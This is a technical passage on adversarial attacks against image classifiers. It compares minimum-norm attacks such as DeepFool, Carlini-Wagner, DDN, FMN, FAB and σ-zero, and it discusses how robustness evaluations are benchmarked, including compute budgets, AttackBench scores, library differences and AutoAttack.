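The evidence on remedies is more encouraging. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than 20 fast training methods and compared them using the same architecture, training schedule and data. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines APGD with other attacks. PGD training reached 44.33%, or 50.49% with weights averaged during training. Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. But they say they applied weight averaging to every method, so the fairer comparison is with the 50.49% figure. The single-step methods fall just short of it, with less than half the training time. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation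 Ratio* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of FGSM that adapts the norm of its step during training. The basic method requires 1.02 times the compute of FGSM training, and with a noisy start and an added consistency term it reaches 49.62% under AutoAttack.

These scores depend on using a stronger attack during development. Pan and Yao used a form of early stopping, keeping the version of each network that did best under 10-step PGD on held-out images. This probably explains why plain FGSM training scored 37.28% in their benchmark rather than zero. Testing with 10-step PGD can still miss a failure. One method, ELLE, averaged 50.74% under that attack, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points over three runs, but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. These figures are consistent with two sound runs and one that had almost entirely collapsed.

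## Minimum-perturbation attacks

PGD's only constraint is a limit on the size of the perturbation, which it enforces by projection. A minimum-norm attack instead has to satisfy the constraint that the model gets the altered input wrong. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) points out that a simple projection cannot enforce this constraint, because there is no known formula for the region of inputs that the model gets wrong.

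The derivatives of the error condition and the distance are little help in finding the smallest perturbation. The model is either right or wrong about an input, so the error condition's derivative is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it is undefined. Following the distance's derivative downhill leads straight back to the original input. Minimum-norm attacks therefore replace the error condition with a penalty computed from the model's scores, a linear approximation of the boundary, or a limit on the perturbation's size that grows after a failure and shrinks after a success.

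### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose a wrong class t and replaced the requirement that the network output t with a loss that is low when it does. Their attack minimises

c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The optimiser is L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates curvature from its recent gradients and, in the version they used, keeps every pixel within bounds. The constant c sets the price of a larger perturbation. If c is too high, the optimiser stays close to the original image and never reaches the target class. If c is too low, it reaches the target with a larger change than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for many values of c and searches for the one that gives the closest successful example. (The paper describes this as the smallest c that works. Since c multiplies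 the size, it should be the largest.)

This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex. For neural networks it only approximates the minimum, but it still found adversarial examples for every network and sample that Szegedy and colleagues studied. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a small MNIST network to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

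Each value of c requires a separate full optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this made training on such examples impractical at the time, which was one argument for FGSM.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dispensed with the penalty by treating the boundary as flat. If the margin were a linear function of the input with gradient g, the best ℓ2 step of length r would point directly against g and lower the margin by r · ‖g‖₂. Reaching zero would therefore take a length of m(x)/‖g‖₂, and the shortest perturbation would be

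δ = −m(x) · g / ‖g‖₂²

This is the perpendicular from x to the boundary. The formula is exact for the linear example in the previous section but only approximate for a network, so DeepFool moves to the point it gives, recomputes the margin and gradient there, and projects again, repeating until the classifier's prediction changes. The method can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the point across.

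The two-variable example, with margin m(u, v) = 1 − u + 0.2v − 3uv, shows how this can fail. The nearest error in ℓ2 is (0.523, 0.349), at a distance of 0.628.

1. At the origin, the margin is 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0.2), with a squared length of 1.04. The step is (0.962, −0.192). A linear margin would be zero there, but the true margin is 0.555.
2. At that point the gradient is (−0.423, −2.685), with a squared length of 7.386. The step is (0.032, 0.202), which leads to about (0.993, 0.009). The margin there is −0.019, so the attack stops.

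DeepFool reports a distance of 0.993, which is 58% more than the true minimum. (The extra 2% would make it 1.013.) The second step corrects v, but the method never corrects the large move in u. Because the perturbation points in the wrong direction, shrinking it until it only just causes an error reduces the distance very little, to 0.975.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary, and the nearest boundary may not be the one for the class with the second-highest score. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the score gap by the length of that gap's gradient. The cat picture from the first section has a gap of 0.8 to "dog" and 3.9 to "fox". If the gradients of these gaps had lengths of 2 and 13, the estimated distances would be 0.40 and 0.30, and DeepFool would step towards "fox". To choose the nearest boundary, DeepFool has to compute the gradient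 of every class's score.

For other norms, only the projection changes. Under ℓ∞, the estimated distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute derivatives, and every feature moves by that amount. On the toy function, the ℓ∞ version takes three steps and ends at about (1.41, 0.84), at three times the true ℓ∞ distance of 0.459. Moving straight back towards the origin from there would reduce the distance to 0.54.

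Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the minimum perturbation. In their experiments, it changed the prediction in fewer than three steps, with smaller perturbations than FGSM or the L-BFGS attack. It is still useful for quickly estimating the minimum perturbation size for many images, but it can greatly overestimate that size, even on a very simple function.

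### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the penalty but designed it more carefully. They built the attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, which a later section covers. For a target class t, the ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ)

h(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} f_i(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ )

The first part of h is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, which is positive until the attack succeeds. The confidence parameter κ is zero by default, so the penalty stops falling once the target's score matches the highest other score. After that, only the distance affects the objective. In an untargeted attack, h becomes max(m(x′), −κ), where m is the usual margin. The constant c now multiplies the penalty instead of the distance, so a larger c gives more weight to success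 relative to keeping the distance small.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that those based on raw scores worked much better than cross-entropy. On MNIST with random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with the score difference and 4.35 with cross-entropy. They attributed this to how much the cross-entropy gradient varies between the original image and the adversarial example. Its average size was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. A value of c high enough to start the search is therefore far too high near the boundary, where the penalty outweighs the distance term. Raw scores change almost linearly between the two points, so a single c can suit the whole search.

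**Keeping pixels valid.** Clipping pixels after each step disrupts optimisers that use momentum. Carlini and Wagner instead replace each pixel with a function of an unrestricted variable w:

x_i + δ_i = (tanh(w_i) + 1) / 2

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change w freely without producing an invalid image. For example, a pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10, and raising w by 1 increases the pixel only to 0.985.

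**Choosing c.** For the toy function with κ = 0, setting c = 0.5 puts the lowest point of the objective at (0.486, 0.314), where the margin is still 0.12, so the attack fails. For c between about 0.51 and 0.67, the objective is convex and its lowest point is the nearest error, (0.523, 0.349). Above 0.67, the objective is not convex, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the lowest point.

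On a network, the tester doesn't know this range in advance, and it differs between images. Rony and colleagues found that the attack's best values of c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases on MNIST, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance over all values of c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

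This search accounts for most of the computation. To compare penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, at each value. That is 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so many of these steps are a precaution. Rony and colleagues used nine values of c and stopped each run early once it stopped improving, but the attack still took about 54,000 gradient computations on MNIST. Random restarts, which Carlini and Wagner also recommend, multiply the computation further.

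The same approach does not work directly for the ℓ∞ norm, because that norm penalises only the largest change. If two pixels have changes of 0.50 and 0.49, gradient descent shrinks the first and lets the second grow, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on the part of each change that exceeds a threshold τ. When all changes are below τ, they reduce τ by 10% and solve again.

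The Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 attack runs an ℓ2 attack and finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the misclassification. It fixes that pixel at its original value and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the remaining pixels, repeating these steps until the ℓ2 attack fails. The result is a small set of changed pixels, though not necessarily the smallest possible.

### DDN: adjusting the limit

Rony and colleagues' decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack runs something like PGD but changes the limit along the way. This takes less computation because it avoids the search over c. The gradient determines the direction of the perturbation, and whether the current point succeeds determines its length. An untargeted attack works as follows.

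1. Start at the original input with an allowed norm of ε = 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current point, rescale it to length α, and add it to the perturbation.
3. If the model got the current point wrong, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If the model got it right, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length exactly ε, then clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. For images, also round them to valid 8-bit values.
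5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and return the smallest perturbation that caused an error.

Rescaling the gradient matters because the cross-entropy gradient can grow by orders of magnitude during the search, so any fixed multiple of it would be a poor step size. Rony and colleagues reduced α gradually from 1 to 0.01 and set γ to 0.05 to suit a run of 100 steps. If every step succeeded, the allowed norm would fall from 1 to about 0.006, or 1.5/255, close to the smallest change that survives rounding.

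The table shows the attack on the toy function, with γ = 0.1 and α fixed at 0.5 to keep the run short.

| Step | Allowed norm | Point (u, v) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | (1.079, −0.216) | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.210 | (1.175, 0.290) | −1.14 |
| 4 | 0.980 | (0.818, 0.540) | −1.04 |
| 6 | 0.794 | (0.639, 0.471) | −0.45 |
| 8 | 0.643 | (0.525, 0.371) | −0.04 |
| 9 | 0.579 | (0.478, 0.326) | 0.12 |
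| 10 | 0.637 | (0.533, 0.349) | −0.02 |
| 12 | 0.630 | (0.529, 0.343) | −0.004 |

The first step goes in the same wrong direction as DeepFool's. The second causes an error, so the limit starts to shrink, while each new gradient improves the perturbation's direction. At step 9, no perturbation within the limit can cause an error, so the limit grows again. One decrease followed by one increase multiplies the limit by 0.99, so the attack gets closer to the minimum as it alternates between success and failure. After 12 gradient computations, the attack reports a distance of 0.630, compared with a true minimum of 0.628.

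DDN still has settings, but they need less careful tuning than c. Rony and colleagues used the same values on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 100 to 1,000 steps, they obtained distances similar to those of the full Carlini-Wagner attack. Like PGD with cross-entropy, though, DDN stalls if the gradient rounds to zero.

### FMN: the same idea for four norms

Step 4 of DDN always rescales the perturbation to exactly the allowed norm. Pintor and colleagues argue that this hinders the attack outside ℓ2, especially for sparse perturbations, because it prevents the attack from exploring nearby points. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It shrinks a perturbation that exceeds the limit but leaves a smaller one unchanged. For ℓ0, where the limit is the number of features that may change, it keeps the largest changes and sets the rest to zero. FMN also uses the margin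 as its loss instead of cross-entropy.

FMN needs no initial limit. Until it finds its first error, it estimates the distance to the boundary in the same way as DeepFool:

ε = ‖δ‖_p + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q

Here q is the exponent of the dual norm: 1 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2, and ∞ for ℓ1. At the origin of the toy function, this gives a first limit of 0.833 for ℓ∞, 0.981 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. All three are too high, but FMN can correct them later because it uses them only as limits. Once it finds an error, it multiplies the limit by 1 − γ after each success and by 1 + γ after each failure. After a success, it also caps the limit at the smallest successful distance so far. Because γ decreases during the run, the limit oscillates less and less around the distance to the boundary.

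A tester can also start FMN from an image that belongs to another class. The attack runs a ten-step binary search between that image and the original to find a point near the boundary, then uses the remaining steps to reduce the distance to the original. This can help on models where the gradient at the original image gives no useful direction.

### FAB: projecting with a pull back to the original

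The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) keeps DeepFool's projection but corrects its main fault. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, explain that DeepFool goes further than necessary because each step looks for the boundary point nearest to the current point, and no step takes the distance from the original input into account. FAB projects both points onto the same flat approximation of the boundary and takes a weighted average:

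x_next = (1 − α) · P(x_current) + α · P(x_original)

P is the projection, which Croce and Hein compute exactly within the allowed pixel range, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. The weight α depends on how far the two points are from the approximate boundary:

α = min( d_current / (d_current + d_original), α_max )

When the current point is close to the boundary, α is small and the attack stays near the current point. The approximation comes from the gradient at that point, so it is less reliable near the original input. The cap α_max limits the pull toward the original input for the same reason.

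On the toy function, FAB's first step is identical to DeepFool's. In the second step, the current point projects to (0.993, 0.009) and the origin projects to (0.026, 0.162). With α_max = 0.1, their weighted average is (0.897, 0.025), which is 0.897 from the origin. The margin is still 0.04, so FAB needs more steps to cross the decision boundary. Croce and Hein lengthen each projection slightly, which speeds this up.

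DeepFool stops at the first error, but FAB continues. It moves the point 10% of the way back towards the original and starts again from there, so over many iterations it follows the boundary towards closer errors. At the end, it removes any remaining excess distance with three evaluations along the line to the original, which take little compute. On the toy function, the stretch of boundary where DeepFool stopped has only one local minimum of distance, which is the true nearest error at 0.628. A network's boundary may have many local minima, so FAB offers random restarts, each starting at half the smallest distance found so far.

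FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the scores by a constant or adding a constant to them does not change its result. Croce and Hein present this as protection against some forms of gradient masking. They count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, although choosing the nearest boundary requires the gradients of all classes, as in DeepFool. The boundary projection attack in *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea in two stages. It first reaches the boundary quickly, then moves along it to reduce the distance to the original input.

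### σ-zero: a smooth count of changed features

The ℓ0 norm has the same problem as the error condition: a count of changed features has no useful derivative. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

where σ is a small positive number, 0.001 by default. A change much larger than √σ, or about 0.03, contributes almost 1, and a much smaller one contributes almost nothing. Changes of 0.3, 0.03 and 0.003 contribute 0.989, 0.474 and 0.009, for a total of 1.47 where the true count is 3. The derivative is large for the middle change and small for the first. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes towards zero and leaves large ones nearly untouched, which is how to reduce a count.

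The attack minimises L(x + δ) + ℓ̂₀(δ)/d. L equals the margin plus 1 while the model classifies the input correctly, and 0 once it doesn't. Dividing the smooth count ℓ̂₀ by the number of features d keeps it between 0 and 1, so no correctly classified input can have a lower objective than an adversarial one. In practice, gradient steps mainly reduce the margin until the model makes an error, and then reduce only the count. If the model classifies the input correctly again, the steps go back to reducing the margin. This alternation removes the need to search for a penalty weight.

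A smooth count leaves many changes tiny but not exactly zero, so after each step σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly when the current point is an error, and falls slightly when it is not. The attack also rescales each gradient so that its largest component is 1. With an initial step size of 1, the first step can move the most influential value across its whole range. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 models they tested.

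ℓ0 results from different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers count changes differently. Cinà and colleagues count the red, green and blue values separately, while Carlini and Wagner normally count a pixel once, however many of its colour values change. The two counts can differ by a factor of three for the same image.

### What these attacks return

A minimum-norm attack minimizes the perturbation needed to cause an error, so its result lies just past the decision boundary, where the winning class and the correct class have almost equal scores. The last point in the DDN table has a margin of −0.004, which in a two-class model means a probability of about 50.1% for the wrong class. A fixed-budget attack keeps lowering the margin within its perturbation limit and usually produces a more confident error.

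A point just across the decision boundary is what a distance measurement needs, but rounding can move it back. Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack's output must be rounded. Carlini and Wagner round their results, adjust individual pixels if rounding has weakened the attack, and report only images that remain valid and adversarial. DDN rounds at every step. A tester who skips rounding may record a distance that no real image file achieves.

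These examples are also less likely to fool a different model, because its boundary lies in a slightly different place. Setting κ above zero helps. The Carlini-Wagner penalty then keeps falling until the target class leads by κ, so the attack returns the nearest error with that much confidence. On the toy function, requiring a margin of −0.5 moves the nearest solution from (0.523, 0.349) to (0.656, 0.477) and raises the distance from 0.628 to 0.811. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, built examples against one and tried them on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, and was close to 100% at κ = 20.

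*AEGIS* (2025), a study of perturbations that stop face-recognition systems from identifying 3D avatars, reports a similar weakness. DDN produced perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of about 5.7, but a face verifier not used in the attack still recognised the avatar in 90% of cases. With fixed-budget PGD at a norm of 6, the verifier recognised it in 80%. These high rates are probably due more to the small size of the perturbations than to the choice of method. The test included only ten people, so the gap between the two attacks is weak evidence that DDN transfers less well.

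Minimum-norm attacks can also fail to find any error, and how these failures are recorded affects the average distance. Leaving them out makes the attack look stronger and the model weaker than they are, because failures tend to occur on the most robust inputs. Carlini and Wagner average over successes only, so they also report the success rate. Rony and colleagues add a median over all images, counting each failure as the distance to a plain grey image. Cinà and colleagues record each failure as an infinite distance, which makes the mean infinite but can still leave a finite median.

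Examples close to the original input may also be useful in adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for five extra epochs on DeepFool examples, which raised average robustness by about half on MNIST. Doubling or tripling the perturbations made the result worse, and they suggest that too large a change can turn one digit into another and teach the network a wrong label. But they also measured robustness with DeepFool, so the result has the same weakness as testing FGSM training with FGSM. Rony and colleagues trained with DDN examples and tested against three attacks, which is a better check.

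### Combining attacks

A tester can run several minimum-norm attacks on the same image and keep the smallest distance, since each distance found is an upper bound on the true minimum. The attack that finds the smallest distance may differ from image to image. Rony and colleagues ran three attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The average of the per-image minimums was 1.69, while the best single attack averaged 1.84.

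*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., July 2026) presents a method for choosing which attacks to run and for how long. It measures the budget in queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one. The algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step, it either adds an attack or gives more queries to one already chosen, picking the option that moves the combined results furthest toward those of the whole pool of attacks per extra query. It stops when the budget runs out. Some attacks end up with 100 or 200 queries instead of the maximum of 1,000, because longer runs rarely improved on what the other attacks had found. The combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 models tested.

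Scionis and colleagues call the best result from the whole pool of attacks the attack frontier, and they score each combination by how close it comes to this frontier. The frontier is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. If every attack in the pool misses that error, a combination can match the frontier exactly and still overstate the distance.

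## Measuring speed against thoroughness

Every attack described so far returns an upper bound, and more computation can usually tighten it. A fair comparison therefore has to measure both how tight an attack's bound is and how much computation it took. Researchers who proposed new attacks rarely did this consistently. Cinà and colleagues point out that successive papers used different models, code and amounts of computation, and that each showed its own attack beating the earlier ones.

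### Counting passes instead of iterations

Papers usually state an attack's length in iterations, but the work per iteration varies between attacks. One step of PGD or DDN takes one forward and one backward pass. A step of FAB takes more, and some implementations compute the gradient of each class's score separately. Under a limit of 2,000 passes, DDN completes 1,000 steps, while one library's version of FAB stops after about 360 forward and 1,620 backward passes. Restarts and the Carlini-Wagner search over c add extra runs that an iteration count may leave out.

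Counting forward and backward passes gives a common measure for all these attacks and for attacks that use no gradients. In their tests of σ-zero, Cinà and colleagues gave it 1,000 steps and gave 2,000 to a competitor that needs only forward passes. Weighting forward and backward passes equally is reasonable because an attack needs only the gradient with respect to the input. Backward passes take more computation in training, which also needs a gradient for every weight.

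### A budget for 10,000 images

The table shows how much computation four attacks take on a test set of 10,000 images, assuming every run goes to its full length unless otherwise stated.

| Attack | Passes per image | Passes in total | Time at 1,000 passes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 2 | 20,000 | 20 seconds |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 400 | 4 million | 67 minutes |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 20 million | 5.6 hours |
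| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of c, stopping early | 108,000 | 1.08 billion | 12.5 days |

Checking the final result adds one forward pass per run, which matters only for FGSM. The Carlini-Wagner row uses the 54,000 gradient computations that Rony and colleagues recorded on MNIST. According to Cinà and colleagues, most implementations default to 10,000 steps for each value of c. Nine full runs at that default would take 180,000 passes per image, or about three weeks for the test set.

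The rate of 1,000 passes a second is an estimate from timings that Cinà and colleagues published. On an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre GPU, 1,000 steps of DDN against a large CIFAR-10 network took 262 seconds. That time appears to cover one batch of 128 images rather than the whole test set, since 1,000 steps of PGD took only about 10 seconds with one image per batch. Newer hardware would shorten all the times in the table, but their ratios would stay roughly the same.

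A fixed-budget attack can stop working on an image as soon as it finds an error. If the first PGD run breaks half of the images, the other nine runs need to cover only the remaining half, and the total falls from 4 million passes to 2.2 million. A minimum-norm attack must continue after finding an error, because a smaller perturbation may still exist. However, one DDN run gives robust accuracy at every perturbation limit, while PGD gives it at only one. Running PGD at five limits takes up to 20 million passes, the same number as DDN.

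### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. They tested 20 attacks, taking code from six public libraries and from the attacks' original developers. This gave 102 implementations, counting code that supports several norms once for each norm. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks:

- For CIFAR-10, they used an undefended network, one with a certified defence, two with different forms of adversarial training, and one whose defence works by obscuring its gradients.
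- For ImageNet, they used an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones.

They attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images, using each implementation's default settings.

Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image. To enforce this without editing the attacks' code, Cinà and colleagues wrapped each network in a program that counts passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but gets no more useful information. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example from the whole run, because some implementations return only the last one, even if an earlier one was closer.

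A fixed-budget attack looks for any perturbation within a set limit, so the researchers ran each attack at about ten different limits per image to find the smallest one that worked. In ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles the limit after each failure. Suppose an attack can succeed on an image only at limits of 6/255 or more. It fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, then succeeds at 8/255. The remaining six runs repeatedly halve the interval between 4/255 and 8/255, which locates the smallest successful limit to within about 0.06/255. The search divides the 2,000 passes among the runs, so each run gets about 200 passes, enough for about 100 steps.

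The score, called optimality, comes from the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. For each network, the researchers build a best-known curve by taking the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the size at which this curve reaches zero, and let A be the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Then

optimality = (A · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A · ε₀ − area under the best-known curve)

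with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best-known distance on every image scores 1, and one that finds no errors within ε₀ scores 0. Averaging over the networks gives the final score, which the published tables show as a percentage.

Take the five images from the first section, with best-known distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 in units of 1/255. Here A is 0.8 and ε₀ is 12, so A · ε₀ is 9.6. Each image contributes its distance to the area, capped at ε₀ and divided by the number of images. The area under the best-known curve is therefore 22/5 = 4.4. Suppose an attack finds distances of 1, 4 and 9 for the second, third and fourth images and fails on the last. Its area is (0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 12)/5 = 5.2, and its optimality is

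(9.6 − 5.2) / (9.6 − 4.4) = 0.846

The failure on the last image does not lower the attack's score, because the most robust image adds the same amount to both areas. That image still affects the score through ε₀. If its best-known distance were 60 instead of 12, the same attack with the same results on the other images would score 0.976. One very robust image can push every attack's score towards 1, so a gap of a point or two near the top may reflect larger differences in distance. Scores for different norms are not directly comparable.

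### What AttackBench found

The table lists some of the CIFAR-10 results from Cinà and colleagues. The number of passes is the average per image over the five networks, and the time in seconds is for whichever network took longest. Targeted APGD runs APGD towards several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

| Norm | Attack | Optimality (%) | Passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD | 97.6 | 1,213 | 626 |
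| ℓ∞ | APGD | 97.5 | 1,530 | 712 |
| ℓ∞ | PGD | 93.2 | 1,990 | 282 |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 62.9 | 60 | 7.9 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 62.5 | 1,961 | 2,314 |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool | 46.8 | 257 | 64 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | 1,996 | 278 |
| ℓ2 | APGD | 92.9 | 1,530 | 709 |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 90.8 | 1,996 | 275 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 40.6 | 511 | 21 |

The scores for FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner come from a separate list of the worst implementations for each norm, so poor code could explain them. This is unlikely for FGSM, since the versions from five libraries scored the same. DeepFool's original code averaged 40.7 in ℓ2, almost exactly the listed score, so its weakness also lies in the method. Part of that weakness is specific to the network that obscures its gradients, on which DeepFool scored 0.9 in both norms. It averaged 58 in ℓ∞ and 50 in ℓ2 on the other four networks, still far below the leaders.

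FGSM's score overstates how well a single step performs, because FGSM computed 20 gradients per image during the search over limits and kept the smallest step that worked. One run at a fixed limit would take far less computation but find fewer adversarial examples.

The Carlini-Wagner attack had to fit its search for c into 2,000 passes, about 2% of the computation budgeted above. Even so, its best ℓ2 implementation averaged 82 over the five networks and reached 96 on the undefended one. These results show that the attack is a poor choice for a small budget, but they don't measure what it can find in a full-length run.

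Fixed-budget APGD, with a search over limits, did about as well as the best minimum-norm attacks in three of the four norms. It tied with DDN in ℓ2 and beat every minimum-norm attack in ℓ∞. In ℓ1 it scored 90.9, against 93.2 for PDPGD, which adjusts its penalty weight during the run. The exception was ℓ0, where the ℓ0 version of PGD scored only 66.7, against 98.4 for σ-zero. A tester who already has a good fixed-budget attack can therefore use it to measure distances in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and needs a specialised attack mainly for ℓ0.

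In the per-network results, trust-region attacks are an intermediate option between FGSM and PGD. They adjust the step size according to how well the linear approximation predicted the last change. In ℓ∞, two variants had an average score of about 80 with 100 to 130 passes per image, about twice as many as FGSM and at most a fifteenth as many as PGD. They took under half a minute on the slowest network. They did worst on the network with obscured gradients, scoring between 62 and 64.

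Nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale or project the gradient, so that its size does not determine the step length. None of them uses a fixed step size. Momentum and optimisers such as Adam are less common among them.

An anomaly in the tables of Cinà and colleagues makes middling scores harder to interpret. A version of APGD from the TorchAttacks library made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. It was counted as successful only on images that the networks already misclassified, so its optimality should be 0, but its listed ℓ∞ scores average 61, close to FGSM's. This looks like an error in how the benchmark recorded some failed runs. The success rate helps to spot such cases, because a working attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on almost every image. FGSM's rate was 97.6%, and this version of APGD reached only 5.2% on the undefended network.

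The preprint and the AAAI 2025 version both report 815 experiments, but their subtotals add up to only 650 (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet). The discrepancy doesn't affect the scores. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a December 2025 summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, reports the same 102 implementations and nine networks and adds no new results.

### The same attack in different code

The choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, APGD's original code scored 90.9 and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 25.6. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, since the original uses one and ART uses five. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes at the first limits the search tried, so the attack never reached the smaller ones. The gap is partly an effect of the benchmark's rules, because at a single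 limit with no cap on passes, five starts would find at least as many errors as one.

On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2 in ℓ2 and 39.1 in ℓ∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9 and 97.0. The researchers noticed that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss. The difference in loss may not fully explain the gap, because the original did slightly better on CIFAR-10 in both norms.

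DDN ranks higher when it skips rounding pixels to valid 8-bit values. The version that ties for first place in ℓ2 appears to skip this step. AdvLib's version with rounding averaged 88.5, compared with 92.9 for the tied version, and scored 82.4 compared with 98.0 on one adversarially trained network.

An attack's speed also depends on its implementation, even when the number of passes is the same. FGSM took 7.9 seconds in TorchAttacks but about 25 to 32 seconds in other libraries, with the same passes and the same score. Targeted APGD took 626 seconds in its original version. AdvLib's version scored 96.8 on average, less than a point below the original, and took 223 seconds on its slowest network. AdvLib is probably faster partly because it alone among these libraries lets each image in a batch have its own limit, which suits a search over limits. A tester who picked an attack by the times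 in the table above might reject APGD as too slow, even though a different library makes it much faster.

Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that crashed TorchAttacks' DeepFool on certain labels and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN during projection. An attack that finishes but returns poor results is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the failure is harder to notice and makes the model look robust.

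### Comparing attacks with exact answers

Optimality compares attacks only with one another. Formal verification provides an absolute standard, but only for very small networks. In the work described in the first section, Carlini and colleagues used a verifier to check the Carlini-Wagner attack on an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and on a copy that they had adversarially trained with PGD.

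| Network and norm | Searches completed | Average distance found by the attack | True average | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In the ℓ1 test on the ordinary network, the verifier completed only six searches, too few to support a conclusion.

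The attack's errors barely affected the comparison between the two networks. Across the 35 ℓ∞ searches that the verifier finished on both, the true average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, so adversarial training made the network 4.2 times as robust. The attack's distances, 0.042 and 0.18, give a ratio of 4.3. An attack that overestimates every model's robustness by a similar proportion can still rank models correctly, but it would overestimate by a larger proportion for a model that obscures its gradients.

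However, if the attack did badly on an image with one target class, it often did badly with the others too. For one picture of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum distortion was between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's result, depending on the target. In the worst cases, gradient descent had initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example for most of the targets. The attack could find the true minimum after a small first step towards it, but a tester doesn't know the direction of that step. Trying every target class is an imperfect safeguard because gradient descent can start badly for all of them.

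Carlini and colleagues report that, as they had expected, iterative attacks did substantially better than single-step ones. The two-variable example from the earlier sections showed the same pattern.

### AutoAttack

Since different attacks fail on different models, a tester can run several and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack is the standard set for testing at a fixed limit. Croce and Hein introduced it in the same 2020 paper as APGD, and most of the published defences that they retested with it turned out less robust than the original papers had claimed. Its standard version runs four attacks in order:

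1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps. This takes about 200 passes.
2. Targeted APGD with a version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes. This takes about 1,800 passes.
3. Targeted FAB, for 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes. At three passes per step, this takes about 2,700.
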